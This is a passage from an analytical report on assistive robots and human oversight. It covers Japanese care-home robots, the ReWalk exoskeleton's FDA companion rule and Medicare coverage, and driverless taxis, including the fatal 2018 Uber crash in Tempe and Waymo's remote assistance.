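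Hug was a lifting machine, which Marshall compares to a small forklift. Staff at Sakura rejected it, perhaps more firmly than they did the other two robots, even though they lifted residents about 400 times a day and more than 80 percent of care workers reported back pain. Wright told Danely, in *Relatives and Robots*, that the staff wanted to care with their own hands and thought it disrespectful to move someone "like a piece of luggage".

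Hug also created work for carers, who had to bring it to each resident before using it. It was too large for some rooms and corridors, where it got in people's way, and it did not suit all residents' bodies. Staff had also valued lifting by hand as a time for jokes and gossip, which the machine interrupted.

Paro is a furry robot seal pup that responds to touch and sound. Some residents enjoyed it. One woman with dementia, whom Wright calls Ito, became so attached to Paro that she wanted to eat with it and take it to her room, and she talked less to other people. Some carers thought Paro was very good for her, but others feared that it was making her dementia worse by encouraging her to withdraw.

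Pepper, a humanoid robot that gestures and talks, was meant to help with recreation. The manager wanted it to sing local songs or the national anthem, but the trial model did not let the home choose songs. Marshall concludes from the book that the robots were of little use to residents unless staff also took part. Carers therefore could not leave Pepper to run an activity while they did something else.

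All three needed someone to clean, store, maintain, update and move them. Wright concludes that the robots displaced human labour rather than replacing it. Staff had more tasks, some of which took less skill, and the home's costs rose. When the trials ended, the manager decided that none of the robots had saved enough work, and Sakura did not adopt them. Managers and staff at several homes that had bought robots told Wright that people had largely stopped using them within a few months.

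The staff did not object to technology in general. They kept records on iPads, and the home later adopted robot vacuum cleaners, which did a job nobody wanted. Hug, however, took over part of a job that they considered central to good care, even though it hurt their backs. Their objection to Hug was close to one of principle, since even a smaller, faster version would have replaced their hands. Its size and slowness were design flaws that the engineers might have avoided by consulting care workers, which Wright found they rarely did.

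Sakura is only one home, and six weeks is a short time to learn to use a lifting machine or notice whether fewer people hurt their backs. In the ministry's survey, by contrast, 84 percent of providers that had bought transfer aids said the aids had reduced the strain on staff. But those providers had chosen to buy the aids, and many of the answers probably came from managers.

### What the residents wanted

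Hundt (2024), in *Can 'Robots Won't Save Japan' Save Robotics?*, agrees with much of Wright's criticism but argues that Wright's book neglects the residents' point of view. Nearly everyone in a nursing home is disabled, and disability activists have long insisted that nobody should make decisions about disabled people without involving them. The book describes what Ito did with Paro and what the staff thought of it, but not what she wanted from it.

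Hundt suggests other explanations for Ito's behaviour. Other care-home residents have found Paro calming and have used it to connect with people. Ito may have found the common rooms too noisy, and taking Paro to her room may have been a way to ask for quiet without explaining herself. Some care-home residents have undiagnosed autism, and an intense interest can be a healthy way for them to cope. If Ito was using Paro to cope, taking it away and pressing her to socialise would remove a source of relief.

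None of this is evidence about Ito, and Hundt says it may not apply to her. But it exposes a weakness in the staff's objections, which were partly on the residents' behalf. Allison notes that the staff objected to the robots, while some residents did not mind or welcomed them. Hundt does not conclude that homes should buy Paro, which is expensive, adds to staff workload and raises concerns about infection. A home that wanted to know whether Hug was disrespectful could start by asking the people it lifted, since some might prefer a carer and others might be glad not to need one.

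### Do robots reduce the number of jobs?

Eggleston and colleagues studied about 860 nursing homes that answered a national survey in 2017. After allowing for differences such as the number of residents and their needs, homes with robots had 3 to 8 percent more staff. This does not show that robots caused the difference, because well-run homes may find it easier both to recruit people and to buy equipment, while homes that cannot find staff may turn to robots.

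To get around this, they used an instrumental variable, something that makes a home more likely to have a robot but does not otherwise affect its staffing. Their instrument was the number of robots that each prefecture planned to subsidise per nursing home. Stanford University's *How robots are easing Japan's elder care worker shortage* calls this a "geographic nudge". Two similar homes might differ in whether they had a robot only because one was in a prefecture with a bigger scheme.

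Suppose one prefecture planned no subsidised robots and another planned one for every two homes. The study's estimates imply that about 21 more homes in every 100 would have a robot in the second prefecture. Suppose homes there also had 6 percent more care workers on average. If the subsidies affected staffing only through robots, those 21 homes must account for the whole difference:

effect of having a robot = difference in staff ÷ difference in adoption = 6% ÷ 0.21 ≈ 28%

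The table compares the results of this method with those of the simple comparison.

| Staff | Simple comparison | With the instrument |
|---|---|---|
| All care workers | +4% | +28% |
| All nurses | +7% | +39% |
| All employees | +6% | +26% |
| Care workers in regular jobs | +3% | −8% (not significant) |
| Care workers in non-regular jobs | +8% | +106% |

All the growth was in non-regular jobs, which are more flexible, have fewer benefits and are often part-time. Homes with robots were also 26 percentage points less likely to report trouble keeping staff. Eggleston and colleagues conclude that robots can ease a labour shortage without displacing workers. They cite related research by some of the same economists that found a correlation between having robots and both less use of restraints and fewer residents with pressure sores.

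The method assumes that the subsidies affected staffing only through robots. But prefectures paid for the subsidies from a wider fund for improving care, so one with an ambitious robot scheme might also have done more to help homes recruit. Eggleston and colleagues adjusted for subsidies aimed at securing workers, found no clear differences between the labour markets of prefectures with and without robot subsidies, and got similar results with the 2016 plans. However, the division in the formula magnifies any influence they missed. If something else had raised staffing by 6 percent in the second prefecture, the estimated increase from robots would be 28 percent.

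The size of the effect is also hard to believe. The average home had 42 care workers, so a 28 percent increase would mean about 12 more people, in homes that often had only monitoring sensors. Statistical uncertainty alone allows a range of 13 to 42 percent. The figures are also coefficients from a logarithmic model, which are close to percentages only when they are small. An exact conversion implies that the number of non-regular care workers nearly tripled, rather than doubled as the paper reports.

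Revenue did not grow significantly, and most homes were already almost full. They probably could not have paid for 12 extra people unless the new staff worked short hours or replaced full-time colleagues. Eggleston and colleagues had no data on hours and accept that the total amount of work may not have changed. The study therefore shows that robots probably did not cut the number of people employed, but not that residents received more care.

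The result for retention needs similar caution. About a third of the homes reported a problem keeping staff, so a fall of 26 percentage points would nearly eliminate it. Few providers report an effect that large. In Fukuoka, 79 percent of providers with robots or information technology said it had reduced their workload, but only 6.5 percent said it had helped to keep staff. Some told the prefecture that the technology had added to the burden on staff who were not used to it.

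### How both studies can be right

Wright found that robots made more work, and Eggleston and colleagues found that homes with robots employed more people. These results are compatible, since a home may hire part-timers to move, charge and clean the machines. The growth was confined to non-regular jobs, which is roughly what one would expect if robots were making care work less skilled and less secure, as Wright had warned they could. But nobody recorded what the additional part-timers did. They may equally have taken short shifts that monitoring sensors made easier to manage, as Eggleston and colleagues suggest.

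The two studies also looked at different machines. Staff had to handle Hug, Paro and Pepper during the working day, whereas a bed sensor stays in place and can save a carer a trip to the resident's room. In a government survey that Eggleston and colleagues cite, 42 percent of workers who had used monitoring robots said the robots reduced psychological strain, and 32 percent said they reduced visits to residents' rooms. The ministry's figures fit this explanation, since owners abandoned transfer aids and communication robots about ten times as often as sensors.

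The economists also counted a home as having a robot even if nobody still used it. Sakura might have counted during its trials, and a home that kept an unused Hug in a cupboard probably would have. So their results are best read as the effect of joining a subsidy scheme that mostly supplied sensors. Wright's work is best read as an account of what happens when a robot takes over contact between a carer and a resident.

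### Staffing ratios as human oversight

Japan requires nursing homes to have at least one care worker or nurse for every three residents. This rule is an indirect form of human oversight because it prevents a home from replacing most of its staff with machines, although it does not require anyone to supervise a robot or be able to stop it. It also ensures that there are people to act on what the machines detect. A bed sensor, for example, is useful only if somebody is free to help a resident who has fallen.

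On average, the staffing rule does not constrain nursing homes, which had one care worker or nurse for every 1.2 to 1.5 residents in 2017. But the required ratio covers everyone a home employs, not just those on duty. In the ministry's survey, 1,150 providers reported at least 20 residents for each care worker at night.

Sensors change the work most at night. Among the 2,705 providers using them, 40 percent had replaced some regular rounds with visits based on each resident's condition, and 36 percent made rounds less often. A fifth had stopped making regular rounds for residents who needed checking at night and instead visited them individually, for example when a sensor went off. Only 3.3 percent had reduced the number of staff on duty.

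A carer who waits for alerts instead of making rounds to check on everyone is on the loop, and learns of a problem only if the sensor detects it. Residents may sleep better without a torch in the room every two hours, but the carer loses a chance to notice something the sensor does not measure. Wright found that care workers often pick up early signs of illness from small changes in a resident's behaviour. Alerts can also be a burden. One home told the ministry that some residents set off the sensors so often that staff had to keep going to their rooms, and it was adding cameras so that staff could check before going.

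Since fiscal 2024, the government has let some homes operate with fewer staff if they use this technology. The exception applies to "specified facilities", a different category from the nursing homes that Eggleston and colleagues studied. A home must plan for safety, divide tasks suitably among its staff and use several technologies, such as monitoring devices. It must also show that it has maintained the quality of care and reduced the burden on workers. Seven homes using the exception reported an average staffing level of 0.90, apparently per three residents, which would be a tenth below the usual minimum.

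By mid-January 2026, only 27 of about 6,000 specified facilities had registered to use the lower staffing level. Among 479 that had not, 39 percent said it was difficult to use several technologies together, and 38 percent were not considering the lower level. In interviews, registered homes described both gains and problems. One had replaced some of its 16-hour night shifts with 8-hour ones, and staff could now take naps. But worries about working at night with so few people made rosters hard to plan, and another home said some of its staff disliked the change.

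## Powered exoskeletons: regulators, insurers and the required companion

Japan's staffing rule keeps people within reach of nursing-home residents who use machines. The United States is stricter about ReWalk, a motorised frame that moves paralysed legs. In 2014 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides what medical devices companies may sell, allowed ReWalk for home use on condition that a trained companion supervise the user. Medicare, the federal health insurance for older and disabled people, did not set a price for it until 2024. The companion rule probably made it harder to answer insurers' doubts, because people who need someone beside them walk less and have less benefit to show.

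### Who moves the legs

The FDA's decision summary, available from Innolitics, a medical device consultancy, describes the controls. The user chooses a mode, such as standing up or walking, on a wrist control. To take a step, they lean forward until a sensor at the pelvis detects the tilt, and motors at the hip and knee swing one leg. They then shift their weight onto that leg and lean again to swing the other. If they stop, the exoskeleton stays standing.

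The user decides when each step begins, and the software determines how the leg moves. Unlike shared control of a robotic arm, this arrangement does not blend the user's commands with the software's. A therapist sets the speed, the bend of the joints and how far the user must lean. The home model does not include the software for changing these settings. Indego, a rival exoskeleton, also responds to leaning. Barrow Neurological Institute's *FDA Approves Indego for More Spinal Cord Injury Patients* explains that Indego users lean back to stop or sit.

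ReWalk cannot balance itself, so the user keeps it steady with two forearm crutches. The device therefore suits only people whose hands and shoulders can bear weight. Its inventor, Amit Goffer, could not walk in it because an accident had left him without the use of his arms and legs, according to JNS's *Israeli inventor creates exoskeleton allowing paraplegics to walk again*.

Several safeguards work without a companion:

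| Problem | What the exoskeleton does |
|---|---|
| The user loses balance while rising from a chair | It sits them down again |
| A leg hits an obstacle | It buzzes and returns the leg to a standing position |
| The wrist control loses contact | It lets the user steer with buttons on the frame |
| The main battery runs low | It buzzes every ten seconds and has a reserve for at least 15 more minutes of walking |
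| All power fails | It sinks slowly into a sitting position |

The last safeguard, which the maker calls a "graceful collapse", needs no electricity. The user's weight turns the motors, and magnetic resistance inside them slows the descent. But the motors bend only the hips and knees, so the frame cannot step sideways to stop the user from toppling over, and the user has to rely on crutches or another person for that.

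### What the FDA required

The maker, then called Argo Medical Technologies and now Lifeward, applied to the FDA in June 2013. The agency approved the application on 26 June 2014 and used it to create a legal category for all walking exoskeletons. *Medical Devices; Physical Medicine Devices; Classification of the Powered Exoskeleton* (FDA, 2015) put them in class II, the middle of three risk classes, and restricted them to prescription use. It also listed "special controls" that every maker must meet, including tests of the motors, software, batteries and wireless link, a training programme, and detailed warnings on the label.

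The order requires clinical tests that consider how much supervision is necessary, and training for the clinician, the user and a companion, but it does not explicitly require every exoskeleton user to have a companion. That requirement comes from ReWalk's conditions of use, which depend on where the spine is injured. People with injuries from the seventh thoracic vertebra (T7, in the middle of the back) down to the lowest lumbar vertebra may use the device at home with a trained companion. People injured slightly higher, from T4 to T6, generally have less control of their trunk and may use it only in a rehabilitation institution.

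FDA slides show similar limits on other early exoskeletons. Indego users also needed a trained companion outside a clinic, and a device from Ekso Bionics could be used only in rehabilitation institutes. The companion rule is part of each product's conditions, so a maker with good evidence could ask the FDA to loosen it.

The rule mainly binds the company, which must market the device and train people accordingly. The FDA does not inspect homes, so a user who stands up without a companion is ignoring the instructions and taking the risk.

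The FDA had more direct control over stair climbing. Users in Europe could climb stairs with the exoskeleton from 2015. The American version had the same hardware and software, but its stair function was switched off until the FDA cleared it on 2 March 2023 (FDA, 2023).

### How much safety a companion adds

The companion is required because the user might fall. The FDA judged that if ReWalk failed to prevent a fall, the user could well suffer a brain injury, a fracture or a further spinal injury. It also warned that a companion who stepped in to help could be hurt. The companion can be "a spouse or home health aide", according to the FDA's announcement (reprinted in ENEWSPF, 2014).

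The maker's training programme teaches a companion to help the user in and out of the frame, check their skin for sores, supervise them on ramps and pavements, and respond when the frame fails. The companion must then pass a test scored mostly on understanding. A companion who "fully understands" a skill gets full marks, and one who needs prompting still passes. This is a modest qualification for steadying a person who may weigh 100 kg without the frame.

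The companion is a human on the loop, so Bainbridge's objection about attention applies. A spouse who has walked beside the user on a hundred uneventful outings may be looking at a phone when a crutch slips. The companion's advantage over a plant operator is that the danger is visible and the remedy is simple, if they are within arm's reach.

The FDA based its 2014 decision on three trials, with 7, 24 and 7 participants. None reported a fall, but nobody walked unsupervised, so the trials cannot show how many falls a companion prevents. In one of the seven-person trials, two people needed a trainer to keep both hands on them as they walked, and another needed one hand. The other four walked without being held, with a trainer close enough to catch them.

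The numbers are also too small to rule out a substantial risk. If each person had a one in 13 chance of falling during such a course of training, there would still be a 5 percent chance of seeing no falls among 38 people. And the setting was mostly easier than a street. In the largest trial, everyone walked on smooth tile but only five people walked on concrete or asphalt.

The evidence on stairs comes from ordinary use. The maker surveyed 47 European users who had climbed or descended a total of 18,038 stairs, an average of 383 each. Its customer database recorded three stair-related incidents among all its European users from 2015 to May 2022. The company blamed them on choosing the wrong mode, ignoring the instructions and a short handle at the top step, and concluded that none was the device's fault. A companion might have caught the first two mistakes, but the company did not report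 whether one was present. The database also included only incidents that customers reported, and someone who stumbles without injury may not report it.

The FDA ordered the company to set up a register of injuries and malfunctions after the launch. The register was meant to provide better evidence and to test whether the training was adequate. The company missed the deadline for starting it, and the FDA sent a warning letter in September 2015.

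So the case for requiring a companion rests more on how serious a fall can be than on any measured reduction in falls. It is still reasonable, because long-term paralysis weakens the bones, and a user who falls in a metal frame may be unable to get up or reach a phone.

However, the rule takes away much of what people buy the exoskeleton for. A wheelchair user can go to the kitchen alone, but the same person in ReWalk has to find a certified companion before standing up to reach a shelf. Someone who lives alone may hardly be able to use it. If no relative is free, the user has to pay a companion. At $20 an hour, one hour a day costs $36,500 over the machine's five-year service life, or 40 percent of what Medicare now pays for it.

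The FDA (2025) kept the companion requirement when it cleared a newer model, ReWalk 7, on 12 March 2025. The device has a control button on the crutch as well as the wrist, but users still need a certified companion when using it at home or in the community.

A self-balancing design may change the argument. *FDA-cleared exoskeleton puts spinal-cord patients back on their feet* (Kardoudi, September 2026) reported that the FDA had authorised Eve, a personal exoskeleton from the French company Wandercraft. Eve balances itself, so a user indoors has both hands free and can, in Kardoudi's example, stir a pot on the stove without help. ReWalk leaves balancing to the user's arms and the companion. But an Eve user has no crutches in hand if the balancing fails, so the need for supervision would depend much more on how reliable the software is.

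### The case against paying, and the reply

By 2017 ReWalk cost about $70,000 and had some 400 users worldwide. According to JNS, most American health insurers had refused to cover it. The Department of Veterans Affairs had agreed to pay for eligible veterans. In June 2017 Blue Cross Blue Shield of Florida lost a court case and had to cover a ReWalk for a member with a spinal cord injury.

Insurers had good grounds for doubt. The trials behind the FDA's decision were designed to show that people could walk in the device with acceptable safety, and had no comparison group using wheelchairs alone. Walking was also slow. In the pilot trial, people covered between 10 and 79 metres in six minutes, while the maker's own test for walking in the community requires at least 110. The best result in any of the three trials was 166 metres, about a third of the distance covered at a normal walking pace.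 Learning to use the device took participants in one trial an average of 45 sessions of one to two hours.

The exoskeleton is therefore a poor means of transport for someone who already has a wheelchair. Its makers and users argue mainly that standing and walking are good for the body and mind. JNS describes a study at MossRehab in Philadelphia in which ten people completed training. Some reported less pain, better bowel and bladder function and less spasticity (involuntary muscle stiffness). They were also willing to use the exoskeleton regularly.

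JNS claims that research "shows definitively" that exoskeletons relieve such symptoms, but results from ten people without a comparison group cannot establish that. The figures in the FDA's summary are less encouraging. Across two trials, researchers measured spasticity before and after in 19 people, of whom 6 improved, 12 stayed the same and 1 got worse.

Ann Spungen, a VA researcher who had called the department's decision to pay "historic", later led a much larger trial. Her team randomly assigned 161 veterans with spinal cord injuries either to continue using their wheelchairs as usual or to have an exoskeleton at home as well for four months (Spungen and colleagues, 2024, *Exoskeletal-Assisted Walking in Veterans With Paralysis*). The exoskeleton group did not do significantly better on measures of mental health or of bladder, bowel and pain problems.

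This trial is the strongest evidence for the insurers. Unlike the earlier trials, it had a comparison group and enough people to detect a sizeable benefit, and it tested the outcomes that supporters had promised. But participants used the exoskeletons less than expected, and Spungen and colleagues suggested that this might explain the result. They recommended finding solutions to the companion requirement.

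If they are right, the trial measured the benefit of an exoskeleton that people can use only when a companion is free. That is the right test for an insurer deciding whether to buy the present device, because its customers will also need a companion. The trial provides weaker evidence about a device that someone could safely use alone. The explanation also remains a guess until a trial compares the two kinds of device, since people may leave an exoskeleton unused because putting it on is tiring or walking in it is slow.

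### How Medicare came to pay

Medicare's long delay also had a legal cause. Medicare can pay only for things that fit a benefit category Congress has written into law. The 2023 rule that settled the matter for exoskeletons gives the example of compression garments for lymphedema, a chronic swelling. The program had never covered them because no category included them, and Congress had to create one.

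On 1 November 2023 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, wrote its long-standing definition of a leg, arm, back or neck brace into regulation. The change, which took effect in January 2024, classifies certain exoskeletons as braces for payment purposes (CMS, 2023). VGM's *CMS Releases CY 2024 Home Health Prospective Payment Final Rule* quotes the agency's view that it would "expedite coverage and payment for newer technology and powered devices".

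The maker told REHACARE that users, doctors and physical therapists had written to the agency in support of a clear category. The category also affects how Medicare pays. Medicare buys braces with a single payment but rents many other kinds of equipment by the month.

CMS took a little longer to set the price. The O&P EDGE's *CMS Approves HCPCS Code for Ekso Bionics Exoskeleton* (2023) reported a proposed price of $94,617, which would also apply to the personal version of Indego, by then an Ekso product. A decision was due in February 2024, but CMS's *DMEPOS Fee Schedule* (2024) records that officials made no final decision on 29 February, received more data, and announced a price on 11 April, effective 1 April. CMS's *Durable Medical Equipment (DME) Center* gives the amount as about $91,032, based on the average that other payers were paying for ReWalk and similar devices.

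Nearly ten years after the FDA's decision, a change in legal classification allowed Medicare to start paying for exoskeletons without settling the question that private insurers had raised. The price reflected what others had paid rather than any estimate of how much the exoskeleton helps. The VA trial came out several months later.

Although Medicare has set a price for the exoskeleton, its contractors must still accept that the device is medically necessary for the person claiming it. Patients normally owe 20 percent of the approved amount, about $18,200 here, unless they have other insurance. CMS gives its price list to the states, but they make many of their own decisions about what Medicaid, the programme for people with low incomes, covers.

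Access also depends on clinics that can assess and train people. In August 2026, Lifeward began a six-month trial arrangement to offer ReWalk 7 through Ottobock Care, which has more than 50 clinics in the United States (Lifeward, 2026). One aim was to build regional expertise in getting insurers to pay. Lifeward needed this more than two years after Medicare set a price, which suggests that claims were still far from routine.

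### Stair-climbing wheelchairs and robotic arms

Payment rules had already helped to end sales of another mobility machine, the iBOT, a powered wheelchair invented by Dean Kamen. It could climb stairs and balance on two wheels to raise its user to standing height. The FDA approved it in 2003, and it cost about $26,000. Depending on their ability, users either climbed stairs alone, holding the handrail, or needed a trained assistant.

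In 2006 Medicare agreed to pay for the iBOT only as an ordinary powered wheelchair. It decided that climbing stairs, balancing and the other special functions fell outside the legal definition of medical equipment, so buyers had to pay for them privately. These functions justified the chair's high price, which would have limited sales anyway. The manufacturer, a Johnson & Johnson company, stopped selling the chair in 2009, and another company later brought out a new version.

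What counts as a medical need rather than an extra can change. In May 2023 Medicare reclassified powered seat elevation on wheelchairs as medical equipment and began covering it nationally for complex powered chairs. Seat elevation, like the iBOT's balancing, lets a seated person reach a shelf or talk to someone at eye level.

Access to wheelchair-mounted robotic arms depends heavily on who pays. Dutch health insurance has paid for the MANUS arm, the model in the Florida study, for some users. Americans who want such an arm have more often had to rely on the VA, a charity or an individual appeal to their insurer. The Dutch arm therefore reached more of the people who wanted it, without needing to work better than the American ones.

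### Who controls the machine after the sale

Michael Straight, a former jockey who was paralysed in a racing accident, had walked in a ReWalk exoskeleton for about ten years when it stopped working in 2024 because of a small fault in the wrist control's battery connection. Straight said Lifeward refused to repair it because the company no longer worked on machines more than five years old. 404 Media reported the dispute in September 2024. Lifeward repaired the exoskeleton about two months after it failed, after Straight had gone to the press and social media.

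The five-year limit has a basis in the FDA's file. The maker expected ReWalk to last five years and tested the joints for that much use, assuming a user would stand up and sit down about 20 times a day and complete a million walking cycles a year. Straight had counted about 371,000 steps in a decade, less than a tenth of the walking the maker assumed for five years.

An exoskeleton's age is a weak reason to refuse to fix its wrist control without inspecting the rest of the machine. Lifeward could fairly reply that batteries and electronics age even when nobody is walking, and that a maker who repairs an old machine may be responsible if it then drops someone. Those risks would be a good reason to inspect the frame before returning it, or to refuse the repair if the joints were unsafe.

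For ten years Straight could start, stop and steer the exoskeleton, but that control depended on whether the company was willing to provide a minor repair. Users are not meant to service the batteries, and the personal model comes without the therapist's software. Owners still depend on the company when Medicare pays for the device, and an owner whose five-year-old machine fails may have to go through the full approval process for a new one.

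A 2022 Colorado law requires makers of powered wheelchairs to give owners and independent repairers access to parts, tools and manuals. A similar law for exoskeletons could let a competent technician fix a wrist control, though a regulator might reasonably allow only people trained by the maker to repair the joints or walking software. The need for such a law may grow, since Lifeward now describes itself as a diversified biomedical company and is developing an insulin pill.

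## Driverless taxis: safety drivers, remote assistance and blind passengers

A ReWalk user needs a companion nearby in case the exoskeleton fails. Companies that test self-driving cars use a similar safeguard, a safety driver who sits behind the wheel while the software drives, ready to take over if something goes wrong. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, now carries paying passengers in taxis with no safety driver. Many blind people welcome this change, but drivers' unions in Boston and New York want the law to require a person in the car or keep the cars off the road.

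### A taxi for people who cannot drive

Waymo's taxis are for the general public, but they act as assistive robots for blind passengers, who cannot drive themselves. The National Federation of the Blind argues in its *Letter to Senate Commerce, Science, and Technology Committee leaders* that national rules for such cars would expand access to transport for seven million blind and low-vision Americans.

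Blind people now depend on relatives, public transport or hired drivers, who sometimes turn them away. Greg Donnelly, who runs the Carroll Center for the Blind in Massachusetts, told Boston councillors that drivers "routinely" refuse blind riders (Cristantiello, 2025, *‘Attack on our way of life’*). In June 2026 the National Federation of the Blind (2026) called for policies that let rideshare companies remove drivers who discriminate.

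Passengers also value being alone. The Star's *Blind Waymo users revel in the joy of riding alone* (2026) describes Brunt, a 28-year-old man born with a rare eye disorder, who sometimes travels an hour to San Francisco just to ride in a Waymo. He likes the "feeling of independence and actually having the control". A letter from the American Council of the Blind describes a ride in Phoenix in April 2025, the first time the letter's writer had travelled alone in a car.

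Brunt has less control over the driving than a user of the feeding robot ADA has over the fork. He chooses the destination and the music, and the software does everything else. But a passenger in an ordinary taxi doesn't steer either, so he loses no control by taking a driverless one, and he doesn't have to ride with a stranger who might have refused the trip. Similarly, participants in Yang and colleagues' study felt no more agency with a hired operator than with a fully autonomous robot.

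Waymo was providing more than 500,000 paid rides a week by May 2026, according to the National Federation of the Blind's *From the Backseat to the Driver's Seat* (2026), but that total does not show how many passengers were disabled. The evidence that driverless taxis improve access is therefore mostly testimony, which establishes that some people benefit greatly, but not how many. A speaker for the Federation's Massachusetts branch told the Boston councillors that the cars could help more blind people find work, which is a plausible hope rather than a measured result.

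People with other disabilities may gain less. Disability Rights Oregon's *Statement on Waymo Driverless Cars in Portland* (2026) welcomes the cars only if they reliably recognise wheelchair users in crosswalks and the companies guarantee accessible service. Some passengers also need a driver's help with things other than driving. At the Boston hearing, rideshare driver Alfred Potter described taking a 90-year-old man home from hospital and finding him somewhere to relieve himself on the way.

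### The crash in Tempe

The best-documented failure of a safety driver happened in Tempe, Arizona, at 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018. A Volvo that Uber had fitted with experimental driving software struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road away from any crosswalk. The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

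The car's radar detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was travelling at 44 mph. The software then repeatedly changed its classification of her.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
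| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

Each time the software changed its classification of her, it discarded the record of where she had been. It therefore treated her as a new object and did not detect that she was walking steadily towards the car's lane. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and its designers had not accounted for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

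The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber's engineers had programmed it to wait one second before emergency braking, so that it could check the hazard or the operator could take over. They worried that false alarms would otherwise make the car brake violently. The software did not warn the operator when the pause began.

After the pause, the car would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision. Otherwise, it would sound an alert and slow gently, even though harder braking would have made the impact less severe. The alert came 0.2 seconds before the impact, too late for anyone to react.

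The pause was a bad design, but it probably mattered less than the software's earlier failure to predict where Herzberg would go. Because Uber also limited how quickly the brakes could build up force, a car that began braking as soon as the software recognised the emergency would have slowed by about 8 mph and still hit her at around 35 mph, compared with the actual 39 mph. Brakes that reached the software's maximum force at once would have slowed the car much more, but not enough to avoid hitting her. Predicting her path during the previous 4.4 seconds, when the software was only tracking her, would have made far more difference.

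The Volvo came with its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking. Uber's system switched both off whenever its software was driving and did not fully replace what they did, so the operator was the main protection in an emergency.

### How much time a watching person had

The operator looked down towards the bottom of the centre console, where her phone was streaming a television programme, about 6 seconds before the impact. She looked up again about 1 second before it, started to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg, and braked only afterwards.

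Suppose that someone else had been watching the road. The car was moving at about 20 metres per second, and police calculated that it could slow by about 9 metres per second every second. If the person took 1.5 seconds to notice Herzberg and press the brake, the car would have needed

20 × 1.5 + 20² ÷ (2 × 9) = 30 + 22 = 52 metres to stop.

The car was 74 metres away 3.9 seconds before the impact. A person who began reacting then, with a reaction time of 1.5 seconds, would have stopped it with about 22 metres to spare. Even a reaction time of 2.5 seconds would have been just short enough. With the 1.5-second reaction time, the person could have begun reacting as late as about 2.8 seconds before the impact, which was 2.8 seconds after the radar first detected the woman.

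Unlike radar, a human driver needs light to see, and on the car's video Herzberg appears only about 2 seconds before the impact. A driver who first saw her then would have braked for only half a second before hitting her at more than 30 mph. However, investigators who went to the site at the same time of night could see considerably further than the video suggests. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

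### Who took the blame

The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It also listed contributing factors, including Uber's weak safety culture, Herzberg's decision to cross where she did while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's poor oversight of testing. Uber had recently gone from two operators in each car to one. It had video of its operators at work but rarely checked it.

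Of these parties, only the operator, Rafaela Vasquez, faced criminal charges. A prosecutor decided not to charge Uber, according to Fox News' *Dashcam catches the moment self-driving Uber hits pedestrian*. In 2020 Arizona prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment in 2023, and the judge gave her three years of supervised probation.

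Abbink warns about the "moral crumple zone", a term the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined for cases in which the nearest human gets the blame, even if that person had limited control over the machine. Elish argues that this protects the technology and its makers.

Tempe fits this description only in part. Vasquez was watching television when her job was to watch the road, and the calculation above suggests that looking up would have been enough. By Abbink's test, which holds people responsible only where they can realistically intervene, she bears some responsibility. But Uber also had a realistic chance to prevent the death. It had switched off the car's factory-fitted automatic braking, removed the second operator and designed software that relied on Vasquez without warning her in time. It made her the last safeguard and did not check whether she was paying attention.

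### Why watching is hard

Bainbridge's argument that people make poor monitors rested on laboratory work begun by the psychologist Norman Mackworth. In *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), people watched a pointer tick around a blank dial for two hours and pressed a key whenever it made a double jump. They missed about one jump in six in the first half hour and about one in four after that. In 2018, Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton found that people in a simulated automated car also spotted fewer hazards and took longer to respond as a 40-minute drive went on.

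Vasquez was already looking away from the road early in the trip, so fading attention does not fully explain the Tempe crash. She looked down for 34 percent of the time the car was moving. Her longest look away lasted 26.5 seconds and came more than 20 minutes before the crash, on her first lap of the route. She had put her phone in place before she set off. The NTSB attributes her behaviour to automation complacency, which is closely related to automation bias and occurs when people who have seen a machine work well stop checking it. On that account, the many earlier trips without incident explain her inattention better than the length of this one.

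After the crash, Uber addressed both problems. It put a second operator back in the car and began monitoring operators' attention as they worked. It also left Volvo's emergency braking on, and changed the software so that it would keep its record of an object's movements and brake hard even when braking could not prevent a collision.

A safety driver's job also gets harder as the car gets better. If improved software causes a fifth as many dangerous situations, the driver goes five times as long between them, on average, and has less reason to expect the next one.

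### Remote assistance

Waymo's taxis have no safety driver. When the software cannot determine how to proceed, for example at a blocked street, the car sends a question to a staff member in an office. That person looks at the camera images and offers advice, while the software continues to steer and brake. Reuters' *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) describes one exception, in which some American staff can prompt a stopped car to creep forward at 2 mph to get out of a traffic lane. Waymo said they had done this only in training.

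Waymo (2026) reports that about 70 remote assistants were on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43 cars. This ratio does not prove that the cars seldom need help. The fleet was providing 400,000 rides a week, and 70 people on duty around the clock supply 11,760 hours of work a week. If each question took 30 seconds, they could answer about 1.4 million questions a week, or three or four for every ride.

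Only the companies know how often remote staff step in. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey asked seven of them for *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), and all seven refused to say. Tesla disclosed that its staff can drive a car remotely at up to 10 mph, which is teleoperation rather than remote assistance. Half of Waymo's remote assistants work overseas and need only a local driving licence.

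Markey's staff were also concerned about connection delays. Waymo reported an average one-way delay of 150 milliseconds to its American staff and 250 to those overseas, and Nuro reported 200. May Mobility's delay was usually between 100 and 140 milliseconds but could reach 500. Delays of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but nobody has established a safe limit for remote advice. Delay probably matters much less for advice, because a person takes far longer to answer than the signal takes to arrive. Waymo told Congress that its assistants respond within seconds.

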